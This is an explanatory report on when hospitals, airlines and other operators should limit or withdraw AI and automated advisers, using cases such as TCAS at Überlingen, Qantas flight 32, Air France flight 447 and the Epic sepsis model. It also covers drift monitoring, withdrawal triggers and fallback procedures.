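Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan evaluated TCAS in service for years, and engineers revised it several times in response. They also fixed a weakness that contributed to the collision. The version on both aircraft could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only after the aircraft had crossed in altitude and were more than 100 feet apart vertically. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending together, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Version 7.1, published in 2008, allows reversals in more of these cases.

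Few AI advisers have all of these properties. A deterioration score has a narrow task, but it uses the same vital signs as the nurse and might be wrong whenever those readings are. A general chatbot has neither a narrow task nor its own sensors. An organisation that wants staff to obey an AI in an emergency should be able to show that the AI meets the same conditions as TCAS. The coordination condition applies only if several people act on the AI's advice at once, as when two control rooms manage parts of one power grid.

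### Pilots still disobey good advice

People do not always obey a well-tested adviser, even when the rule is clear. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, used radar data from nine million flight hours to study how pilots responded to TCAS instructions. It classed only 38% of the instructions as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots still flew almost a third of instructions incorrectly. For instructions to climb or descend, opposite reactions reached 22%, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

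Pilots reported better compliance than the radar study found. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots said they had not followed 15% of instructions. The radar study probably counted as non-compliance slow or weak responses that pilots remembered as compliance. The most common reason pilots gave for not following an instruction, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft. Ignoring an instruction for this reason is risky because, as ICAO warns, the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered it.

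In the survey, 6% of responses were the opposite of what was instructed. If two crews react independently at that rate, at least one will go the wrong way in about 12% of encounters in which both receive an instruction. Most of those encounters would still end without a collision, but a crew that obeys loses part of its protection when the other does not.

EUROCONTROL reports that regular simulator sessions with realistic, unannounced scenarios make pilots less likely to ignore an instruction. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a TCAS course but had not practised in a simulator. Simulator training teaches people to follow advice that is nearly always right. Similar training would be dangerous with an AI that is often wrong in emergencies, because staff would follow the AI's mistakes more quickly.

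### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst at about 7,000 feet, shortly after take-off from Singapore. Debris tore through the wing and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. According to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*, the crew then faced more than 50 messages from ECAM, the aircraft's computerised monitor, which reports faults and displays the procedure for each. The messages covered hydraulics, electrical power, brakes, fuel, flight controls and the aircraft's centre of gravity.

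ECAM is an adviser, though it does not use AI, and it was operating outside the conditions that best suited its procedures. Engineers write such procedures mainly for one fault or a few related ones, so a sensible response to a single fault can be harmful if something else has broken too.

The crew judged the messages one at a time. Aircrew Buzz (2010) recounts that they first continued the engine-failure procedure, which included an automated transfer of fuel between tanks. When later messages called for more transfers, they declined because they did not know whether the damaged fuel system was sound. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes. *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the official Australian investigation by the ATSB, reports that the aircraft landed safely after the crew had completed the required actions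 for a "multitude of system failures".

A rule to obey every ECAM message would have required the crew to move fuel through a damaged system. Switching ECAM off would have removed their best list of what was broken. The crew did well because they used the messages mainly as information and decided for themselves which procedures to carry out.

They could do so partly because the aircraft could still fly, which gave them time, and because there were five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three. A nurse alone on a ward could not do the same with 50 alerts, so the best restriction there may be one that removes the recommendations but keeps the measurements on the screen.

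### Finding the boundary with bad inputs

Limits can fail when they depend on the same data as the advice. The TCAS instruction at about 100 feet, which came after an apparent radio altimeter fault, is an example. A hospital that hides its score when blood pressure is outside the tested range has the same weakness, because a faulty monitor can show normal pressure for a patient in shock.

But some limits rely on evidence from outside the adviser. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, part of British aviation law, lets pilots switch TCAS to announcing traffic without giving instructions when an abnormal procedure or the aircraft's performance requires it. After an engine failure, for example, an aircraft may be unable to climb as fast as a TCAS instruction requires. The crew learns of the failure from the engine instruments, so they can apply the limit even if TCAS is faulty.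 But people can forget to end such a limit. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day flew in this reduced mode for longer than the rules allow.

An order of priority also works without anyone having to find the boundary. Pilots who get both a stall warning and a TCAS instruction to climb do not have to work out which system has better data, because the rule is to deal with the stall first.

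Withdrawing an AI adviser under extreme conditions also depends on somebody recognising that conditions are extreme. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which an airliner is approaching San Francisco and its AI weather monitor misses a microburst, a sudden and violent downdraught. The crew notices only when the aircraft is losing height quickly, and then has twice the work to do in half the time. A rule to withdraw the AI in dangerous weather would not have helped if the crew relied on that same monitor to detect it.

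The advantage of full withdrawal is that its trigger can be crude. Suppose a hospital's laboratory system starts sending results to the wrong patients' records. Working out which of the AI adviser's scores are still sound could take hours, but the hospital can withdraw them all in minutes. It loses some good advice, but it can be certain that nobody is following a score based on another patient's results.

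A crude boundary can also block useful advice. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the airliner's TCAS had worked as designed, but its height limits prevented it from giving the instruction that might have helped the crew avoid the helicopter.

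The limits exist because an instruction to descend near the ground can cause a fatal crash, so the accident does not prove they were a mistake. Proposed legislation would only have the FAA study whether lowering the heights is feasible, and the NTSB wants more than that. A hospital that sets a wide margin around extreme conditions should also expect to lose some warnings that would have saved someone, and should check from time to time whether better equipment allows a narrower margin.

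### Whether the fallback works

The last premise, that a workable fallback exists, is the easiest to assume but often the weakest. At Überlingen, the fallback for TCAS was a controller covering two workstations, with no direct telephone lines and an old radar picture. The conditions that make an AI unreliable can also weaken the fallback. A storm that cuts off data from part of a power grid may also prevent engineers from getting there to inspect it. If managers have reduced staff because the AI was there, or skills have faded through lack of use, the planned fallback may not work.

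The controller in Zurich had also lost an adviser, the visual conflict warning, which maintenance had shut off. It would have shown the danger about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know it was off, and nothing on the screen indicated it. BFU considered the remaining radar functions good enough for safe work, and air traffic control has to manage when such warnings are unavailable. But the maintenance took place while the second controller, the person most likely to make up for the lost warning, was resting.

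A safe fallback has to outperform the AI only in the conditions that would lead to the AI's withdrawal. Nurses who calculate the National Early Warning Score by hand might miss patients whom a machine-learned score would normally find, yet still do better than a machine-learned score that is receiving the wrong laboratory results. Staff have to practise switching to the fallback beforehand, because an abrupt handover can itself be dangerous, as it was on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

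### When limits suffice and when withdrawal is better

Full withdrawal suits an operation where a fault could affect any of the advice, checking would take too long, and people can do the work safely another way. In other operations, an organisation will usually do better to keep the advice that is supported by separate data.

| | Limits suffice | Withdrawal is better |
|---|---|---|
| **State of the inputs** | Staff know which data are bad, and other advice does not depend on them | The fault may affect any of the advice, and nobody can trace it quickly |
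| **Time available** | Staff can check each piece of advice, or must act within seconds on a proven system they have practised obeying | Staff have time to do the work themselves but not to check the AI as well |
| **Quality of the fallback** | It is weak, understaffed or dependent on the same data | It is staffed, practised and uses separate data |
| **Reversibility of error** | Staff can notice and undo a wrong step | One wrong step may be fatal, and working without the AI carries less risk |

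Withdrawing an AI adviser is most useful when people have enough time to work without it but not enough to investigate its advice as well. A nurse with ten minutes can assess a patient properly, but may not have time to also find out why the score differs from that assessment. With seconds left, nobody can check the advice or switch to another way of working, so the organisation has to decide beforehand whether people should obey the system or ignore it. With an hour, a well-staffed crew can treat the advice as one source among several, as the Qantas pilots did.

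If the rows support different decisions, the organisation should first check whether it has a fallback, because without one, withdrawing the AI leaves staff with no advice instead of doubtful advice. A grid operator who has lost half of the measurements in a storm, and has no other way to rank the overloaded lines, should probably keep the AI's ranking for the part of the grid that still sends data. The operator should hide the AI's recommendations for the rest and test any proposed switching in a simulator that uses the surviving measurements.

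The next consideration is whether harm from using the AI would be harder to reverse than harm from working without it. Giving a powerful drug on bad advice may cause irreversible harm, but so may giving it too late. In the hospital with the mixed-up laboratory results, nurses can still measure vital signs at the bedside without the score, and doctors can repeat urgent tests. The hospital should withdraw the score for every patient, including those whose results look normal, because a normal result may belong to someone else.

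## Deciding when to withdraw the AI

An organisation sometimes has clear evidence of a problem, such as laboratory results in the wrong patients' records. More often it has only hints, such as a rise in alerts or complaints from nurses, and must decide whether they justify removing the AI's advice. Managers will find it hard to make that decision well in a busy week, especially if the system was expensive. If they set triggers for withdrawal beforehand, they can debate most of the decision at a quieter time.

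A trigger needs a measurement, a limit and a period, as in "Withdraw the score if a ward gets more than 50 alerts a day for three days". A rule such as "Withdraw the score if it becomes unreliable" is too vague to be a trigger, because two managers looking at the same ward could disagree about whether it applied.

### What a trigger can measure

An organisation can set triggers on the AI's inputs, its outputs, the people who use it, or their surroundings. The delays below are rough estimates for a hospital ward.

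| Basis of the trigger | Example of a measurement | Delay before it gives a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: failed sensors | Share of readings missing or frozen | Minutes |
| Inputs: distribution shift | Difference between this month's patients and last year's | Days to weeks |
| Outputs: alert volume | Alerts per day | About a day |
| Outputs: error rate | Emergencies that the AI missed | Weeks to months |
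| People | Overrides, slow responses, complaints | Hours to weeks |
| Surroundings | A cyberattack, a flood, a new disease | None, and sometimes there is advance warning |

Distribution shift takes longer to detect than a dead sensor because software has to compare a batch of recent data with older data, and small batches differ by chance. Some shifts come from the hospital's own computers. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse after a switch to data-management software that recorded identical measurements slightly differently. It also cites insurance data from the American switch to new diagnosis codes, when one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell in frequency by over 20% at once. A hospital knows the date of such a change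 in advance, so it can use the change itself as the trigger for hiding the AI's advice until someone has checked the first results.

Hospitals can monitor an AI adviser's inputs without knowing what happened to the patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that one such monitoring system, tested on data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, detected shifts caused by changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. But a change in the inputs does not always make the advice worse.

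Counting errors is more direct but much slower. Nobody can mark a sepsis prediction wrong until the patient has gone home without sepsis. Many organisations never count errors at all. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had plans for monitoring after release. van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, found that 66% of studies of algorithms already in use did not report the algorithms' accuracy in practice. Of the three studies that did, one reported an improvement and two reported a marked decline.

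Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues recommend in *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) that hospitals also track how many alerts staff receive, how often they override them and how long they take to act. A rise in overrides may mean that the advice has got worse, or only that the ward is busier. Bad advice may also produce few overrides. Van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed one algorithm for which the share of patients without sepsis who set off alerts rose from 4% before it was in use to 20% in use. Clinicians still responded to between 77% and 84% of the alerts, so a trigger based on overrides might never have fired.

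Events around the AI, such as a flood or a cyberattack elsewhere in the building, can justify withdrawing it before it has given any bad advice. CISA and its partners ask plants to add attacks on the AI and its failures to their incident response plans. Surrounding events are an early but crude trigger, because they may not affect the AI at all.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when an inpatient's score reached 6.

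Researchers there tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

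Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted, since a prediction is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment.

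The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Of the patients who set off an alert, 12% had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all those with the condition, whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

The hospital had paused the alerts in April 2020, before these results appeared, because nurses reported too many of them. This was between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts had reached "levels that felt untenable".

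*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts the model would have generated in four health systems, including Michigan's, with the limit set at 6. Each row of the table covers the week starting on the day shown.

| Days after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients generating alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
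| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first row and the week starting on day 21, the share of patients generating alerts rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, as hospitals cancelled elective surgery.

The study shows that the alerts had become a burden, but it did not measure the model's accuracy, so it does not prove that the model was failing. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), which Singh also co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that the alerts were spurious because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That explanation is plausible, but the patients who remained in hospital were also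 sicker. More than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been about people in real danger. Even accurate alerts can be too many for nurses to answer, and hospitals had designed many of their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections.

The weekly counts also show that the choice of measurement affects when a trigger fires. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the fall in the number of patients would still have raised the share of patients generating alerts from 9% to 14%. A trigger set at 13% could therefore have fired just because the hospital had postponed operations such as hip replacements. A trigger set at 1,000 alerts a day, slightly above the highest count in the eight weeks before the first case, would have fired in the week starting on day 14. If Michigan followed the average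 pattern, that was at most two weeks before the nurses' complaints led to the pause. A trigger based on the first COVID-19 patient would have fired earlier still, but the hospital would have lost the alerts for two weeks in which their number was normal.

Michigan later restored the alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan and three other health systems used the original model until they replaced it with version 2. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Across 227,091 hospital visits, version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 at Michigan and up to 0.92 elsewhere, while the original ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

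The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to do this ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the original's AUC in outside tests had ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

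### How likely a failure has to be

Michigan paused the alerts without proof that the model was failing. A short calculation shows when that is reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is failing, meaning that people would now do better with the fallback. Let *F* be the harm from removing an adviser that works, and *M* the harm from keeping one that is failing, both measured until the next review.

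Withdrawing the AI is a mistake only if it works, so the expected cost of withdrawal is (1 − *p*)*F*. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is failing, so the expected cost of keeping it is *pM*. The organisation should withdraw the AI when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If *F* is 2 and *M* is 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. If a weak fallback raises *F* to 8, the threshold is 8/16, or 50%. A weak fallback would probably also lower *M*, because switching to it would prevent less of the harm. If *M* fell to 4, the threshold would rise to 8/12, or 67%.

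If an organisation withdraws an AI as soon as the probability that it isn't working reaches 20%, the AI will turn out to have been working in four out of five cases. Managers should expect this and not treat each unnecessary withdrawal as a blunder, or staff will start to wait for certainty before acting.

At Michigan, *F* was probably small, because before the pandemic the model had found few patients whom clinicians were slow to treat. *M* included the time of nurses who had very little to spare. Pausing the alerts was therefore probably right even if the model was more likely to be working than failing. *F* can be much larger where staff depend on an AI. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test both versions silently, because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care.

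CISA and its partners advise plant owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits. They give no numbers, understandably, since *F* and *M* differ from plant to plant. *SMART*, a documentation standard for clinical AI, gives a numerical example in which the hospital reviews the model every quarter and revalidates it if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%. These limits are clear enough to use, but the example leaves open whether staff should keep seeing the model's advice while it is being revalidated. A quarterly review could also have missed the whole rise in sepsis alerts in 2020, which took about three weeks.

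### Drift monitors and false alarms

A drift monitor is software that compares an AI's current inputs or outputs with those from a reference period and raises an alarm if they differ too much. How likely it is that the AI is failing depends not only on the alarm but also on how often the AI fails and how often the monitor is wrong.

Suppose an AI is failing in 5% of months. The monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those months and in 10% of the months when the AI works. Over 1,000 months, it would raise 40 genuine alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that the AI is failing after an alarm is about 30%. That is enough to withdraw the AI if the threshold for withdrawal is 20%, but if the threshold is 50%, the organisation should look for more evidence. If nurses are complaining too, and such complaints are three times as likely when the AI is failing, the probability rises to 56%. This assumes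 that the complaints and the alarm are independent. If a busy week caused both, the complaints would add much less evidence.

A monitor that checks many things raises more false alarms. If it tested 20 unrelated inputs every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would raise at least one on 18% of days, or more than once a week, and staff would soon stop reading them. Wider limits reduce the number of false alarms but delay the genuine ones. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three drift detection methods on X-rays, including some from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that detection depended heavily on sample size. A small hospital may therefore need weeks to detect a shift that a large one finds in days.

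Monitoring the error rate avoids some of these problems, but it can make successful warnings look like false alarms, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. If staff act on an AI's warning and prevent the emergency, the records show a warning with no emergency after it. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and treatment saves 20 of them. The AI was right about all 30, but the records show only ten, so the hospital could withdraw an AI that was working well.

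A hospital could get an accurate figure by hiding the score for randomly chosen patients, but those patients would lose its protection. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many emergencies treatment prevented, which worked in simulations but relies on an untestable assumption. They also show that the measured share of unflagged patients who remain well stays accurate without correction. Emergencies among unflagged patients are therefore a better trigger for withdrawal than apparent false alarms. Their result assumes that the AI influences staff only through its alerts. If staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance, the AI may cause some of these emergencies, but that would also be a reason to withdraw it.

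Some hospitals may use a second AI to grade the first. The grader can drift as well, for instance when its developer updates the underlying model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends running the grader on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to see whether its behaviour has changed. But old cases cannot show whether the grader is reliable on today's patients, so clinicians should also review new cases.

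### Who notices first

At Michigan, the nurses' complaints led to the pause. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that people are good at noticing too many alerts and bad at noticing too few. The study covered alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that followed written rules and did not use AI. After a software upgrade, the system produced about 1.24 million alerts in a period when the researchers expected 381,000. The record of one healthy two-month-old boy included reminders to order mammograms and cholesterol tests. Many users reported the fault immediately.

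Another alert reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Someone edited its rule, apparently by mistake, and it stopped working for 850 days, so doctors did not receive about 177,000 reminders. The researchers discovered this only when they plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 alerts had appeared over several years. A third alert recommended thyroid tests for patients on the heart drug amiodarone. It began to fail in November 2009, when the internal code for the drug changed. A researcher found the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the system.

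An organisation should therefore set a lower limit on the number of alerts as well as an upper one. A lower limit would have detected the failure of the lead alert within days. The failure of the thyroid alert would have been harder to detect, because the records of patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the number of alerts fell slowly.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits slow changes like this, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists it among the methods that researchers now use to monitor clinical AI. Each day, the software calculates how far the number of alerts fell short of the expected number, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total. It resets any negative total to zero and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a set limit. A shortfall of five alerts beyond the allowance could be due to chance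 on a single day, but 20 such days in a row would bring the total from zero to 100, enough to trigger an alarm if the limit is lower than that.

The sepsis model fits the same pattern. It had been missing two-thirds of sepsis patients before the pandemic, but the hospital paused it because it sent too many alerts. Nurses see every unnecessary alert, but a patient whose sepsis the model missed looks like any other patient who got worse.

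Staff reports are still worth encouraging because they can arrive within hours and cover problems that no monitor measures. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to make reporting easy, acknowledge each report, and tell the person who made it what was done. Staff who hear nothing back are unlikely to keep reporting.

### Emergencies that nobody foresaw

Preset triggers are limited because people can write them only for problems they have imagined. Few hospitals in 2019 would have listed a new coronavirus as a reason to switch off a sepsis score.

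The objection is strongest against triggers that name a cause. A limit of 1,000 alerts a day works equally well whether the cause is a pandemic, a software bug or a faulty batch of thermometers, and nobody has to foresee any of them. But this kind of trigger still misses failures that don't change the quantity it measures. If a score starts flagging the wrong patients at the usual rate, the alert count stays normal.

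Staff therefore also need a discretionary trigger. The organisation decides in advance that certain people, such as the nurse in charge of a ward, can call for withdrawal on their own judgement, even if no measurement has crossed a limit. A nurse could then call for withdrawal on seeing that the AI has given low scores to the three sickest patients on the ward, long before the hospital has counted enough errors to be sure there is a problem.

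Staff discretion cannot replace the measured triggers, though, because people can miss an AI's failures. In the Ohio State experiment, participants did not reliably notice misleading predictions, and at the Brigham nobody noticed for years that alerts were missing. Some staff may also call for withdrawal because they are tired of the alerts. Withdrawing the AI for that reason does little harm if the fallback is good and someone reviews the decision within a day or so. If the fallback is weak, the organisation could ask for a second opinion before withdrawing the AI, if there is time.

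Waiting too long may be the more common problem. A nurse who thinks there is a 25% chance that the score is wrong will probably feel too unsure to speak up, but if the threshold for withdrawal is 20%, that is enough reason to withdraw the score. Trainers should tell staff this directly, and say that nobody expects them to prove the AI is failing. The organisation should be stricter about letting people keep an AI running after a measured trigger has fired. Anyone who does this should have to record the reason and set a time for the next check.

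## Removing the AI's advice and restoring it

Once a trigger has fired, the advice has to disappear from every place where staff might see it. How it is removed affects whether staff notice, whether they know what to do next, and whether the advice comes back too soon.

### Ways to remove the advice

Software can remove the advice automatically, or a person can order its removal. Automatic removal takes seconds and suits faults that software detects reliably, such as a dead data feed, but it surprises people, often when they are already busy. Removal by a person is less surprising, but it happens only if somebody recognises the problem.

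Removal can also be sudden or staged. If a hospital's deterioration score is slowly becoming less accurate, the hospital could withdraw it one ward at a time and lend each ward an extra nurse for its first day without the score. Staging is a poor choice when the score is using the wrong patients' laboratory results, because the last wards would go on following false scores for days. During a staged removal, everyone needs to know which wards still have the score.

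Partial removal keeps whatever advice is still sound, but an organisation can easily leave more in place than it intended. In a hospital, the same model may produce a number, a coloured flag, the order of a list and a message to a doctor's pager, and a technician who hides the number may not know about the pager. The hospital should list every output when it approves the AI for use. The list should include copies, because a handover sheet printed at 7 a.m. still shows the old scores at noon.

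Staff need to know which advice has been removed, when it was removed, and what to do instead. A notice such as "Risk scores off since 14:10. Add up NEWS for every patient" is more useful than "Service unavailable". The notice should appear where the score used to be, because staff will look there.

### Air France flight 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when guidance disappears and returns automatically. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorder data.

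The aircraft measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked them and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust disconnected about three seconds later. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

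During the failure, no airspeed display was wrong for more than about a minute. BEA's simulation showed that without control inputs from the pilot, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but changed little in height.

The crew also lost their flight directors, which are advisers that do not use AI. A flight director draws green crossbars on the pilot's main display to show how to move the controls to reach or hold a chosen flight path. The bars vanished when the speed readings failed, but the flight directors stayed switched on, so the bars came back whenever the computers accepted the readings again.

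| Time | Bars | What they guided the pilot towards |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:08–17 | Hidden | |
| 2:10:17–21 | Shown | The cruising altitude |
| 2:10:21–26 | Hidden | |
| 2:10:26–36 | Shown | A climb of 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:36–42 | Hidden | |
| 2:10:42–43 | Shown | A climb of 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:43–47 | Hidden | |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Shown | A climb of 1,400 feet per minute |

The change from holding altitude to climbing appeared only as a short code on the display, and the crew never called it out. Four seconds after the bars returned at 2:10:47, the long stall warning began. The pilot needed to lower the nose, but the bars indicated that it should go slightly up.

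### How much the bars influenced the pilot

The flight recorder did not store the position of the bars, so BEA had to recalculate it from incomplete data. During the stall warning, the aircraft's symbol stayed close to the horizontal bar and on average slightly above it. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the bar, perhaps believing it would hold the cruising level. It lists the bars among several possible reasons the crew did not respond to the warning, but writes that it is "not sure" the crew followed them, or even noticed them appear and disappear.

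The headline of AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) goes further than the evidence. The flight director bars probably did not start the climb, since the aircraft was already climbing when they reappeared at 2:10:26, and at first they indicated nose-down. A weaker but still serious claim is that they may have helped keep a confused pilot on a fatal path.

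BEA suggests that the bars became more believable because they disappeared and reappeared, since a pilot could assume that the computer showed them only when they were valid. An AI that hides its advice when the data are bad could make its advice more believable in the same way. If a score vanishes and comes back ten minutes later, a nurse may reasonably assume that something has checked it.

The computers checked whether the speed readings agreed, but readings can agree and still be false. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0124R3* (2017) explains that if two wrong airspeeds became similar, the flight director bars would reappear and the crew could switch the autopilot back on, which might then move the nose abruptly. Later software prevents the autopilot from engaging when airspeed is unreliable.

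Valid airspeed readings did not ensure good advice from the flight directors either. According to BEA's reconstruction, the two airspeeds they used were valid again by 2:10:46, a second before the bars reappeared for their longest period. By then the aircraft was close to stalling, and the bars' target was a climb. An organisation that restores an AI as soon as its data recover could also bring back bad advice, because the situation may have changed while the advice was missing.

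BEA recommended that EASA review how the bars return and, in particular, when the crew should have to switch them back on. Crews already had to switch the autopilot and automatic thrust back on themselves. BEA argued that having to press a button would also prompt the crew to check what the guidance was aiming at. It also recommended that the bars either disappear or give appropriate guidance during a stall warning.

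EASA replied in its *2014 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* that the computers on Airbus's A320, A330 and A340 would be changed so that a stall warning would disconnect the flight director. It had not yet decided whether to require the change on aircraft already in service.

The crew also got little help in understanding what they had lost. Their computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the danger. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. BEA cites research showing that busy people can miss rare alarms and tend to favour what they see over what they hear. An organisation should therefore not rely on sound alone to tell staff that an AI has stopped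 advising.

### The procedure for unreliable airspeed

Crews already had a procedure that would have kept the bars off the screen. The memory items in *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, from an Airbus manual text of May 2012, apply if the failure affects the safety of the flight:

1. Switch off the autopilot and flight directors.
2. Switch off the automatic thrust.
3. Set a fixed nose angle and engine power.

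The training slides *A340 Unreliable Speed Indication* list the settings as 15° and full power just after take-off, 10° and climb power from there up to about 10,000 feet, and 5° and climb power above that.

The first two steps remove everything that might act or advise on a false airspeed, so the crew don't have to work out which parts are still reliable. Barthe (2007), in Airbus's safety magazine, explains that a blocked Pitot probe can make the autopilot and flight director wrong but leaves the altitude and vertical speed readings correct, so the crew can keep using those readings. Switching the flight directors off also prevents their bars from returning automatically.

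The crew can carry out the third step immediately because they only have to remember two numbers, the nose angle and the power setting, and don't have to calculate anything. An aircraft held at a known nose angle and power settles at a roughly predictable speed, so pilots can fly it safely for a while without seeing the speed. The nose angle comes from motion sensors, which do not need the Pitot probes.

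Pilots look for the cause only once the aircraft is stable. They level off, find more exact settings in a handbook and then work out which speed source has failed. Investigating before then is dangerous, as it was on flight 447, where one copilot was reading fault messages when the other needed closer watching.

This is a good design for a withdrawal procedure, but crews seldom used it. BEA examined 13 earlier airspeed failures on A330s and A340s and found no sign that any crew had carried out the memory items. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, mostly because the pilots held a normal nose angle or descended. In effect, they used part of the third step without the first two. These events are therefore not evidence that the procedure worked, but they do support falling back on a familiar nose angle.

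The condition at the top of the procedure was one obstacle. In 2008, Airbus told Air France that crews should use the memory items only when safety was compromised, and that this was not the case in cruise. Air France had also split the procedure in two. A crew that judged the flight to be safe would go straight to the second part, which did not remind them to switch off the automatic systems. BEA wants crews to call for the procedure automatically when there is a speed anomaly, without having to understand the problem first.

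Training was another obstacle. The flight 447 pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator, but the simulated failure happened shortly after take-off, when they expected it, and produced no fault messages. The real failure happened at high altitude and produced many, and the pilots did not connect it with what they had practised.

A hospital could write a similar procedure for its deterioration score. The procedure should start when staff have reason to doubt the score. The nurse in charge would switch off the score, the ranked list and the alerts with one control. Nurses would then take a full set of observations from every patient, starting with those who had worried them most, and add up each patient's NEWS. Staff would telephone the computer department about the problem only after finishing these checks. They should practise the procedure on a busy shift, without warning. How well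 nurses work without the score depends on skills that the hospital has to maintain separately.

### Silent loss

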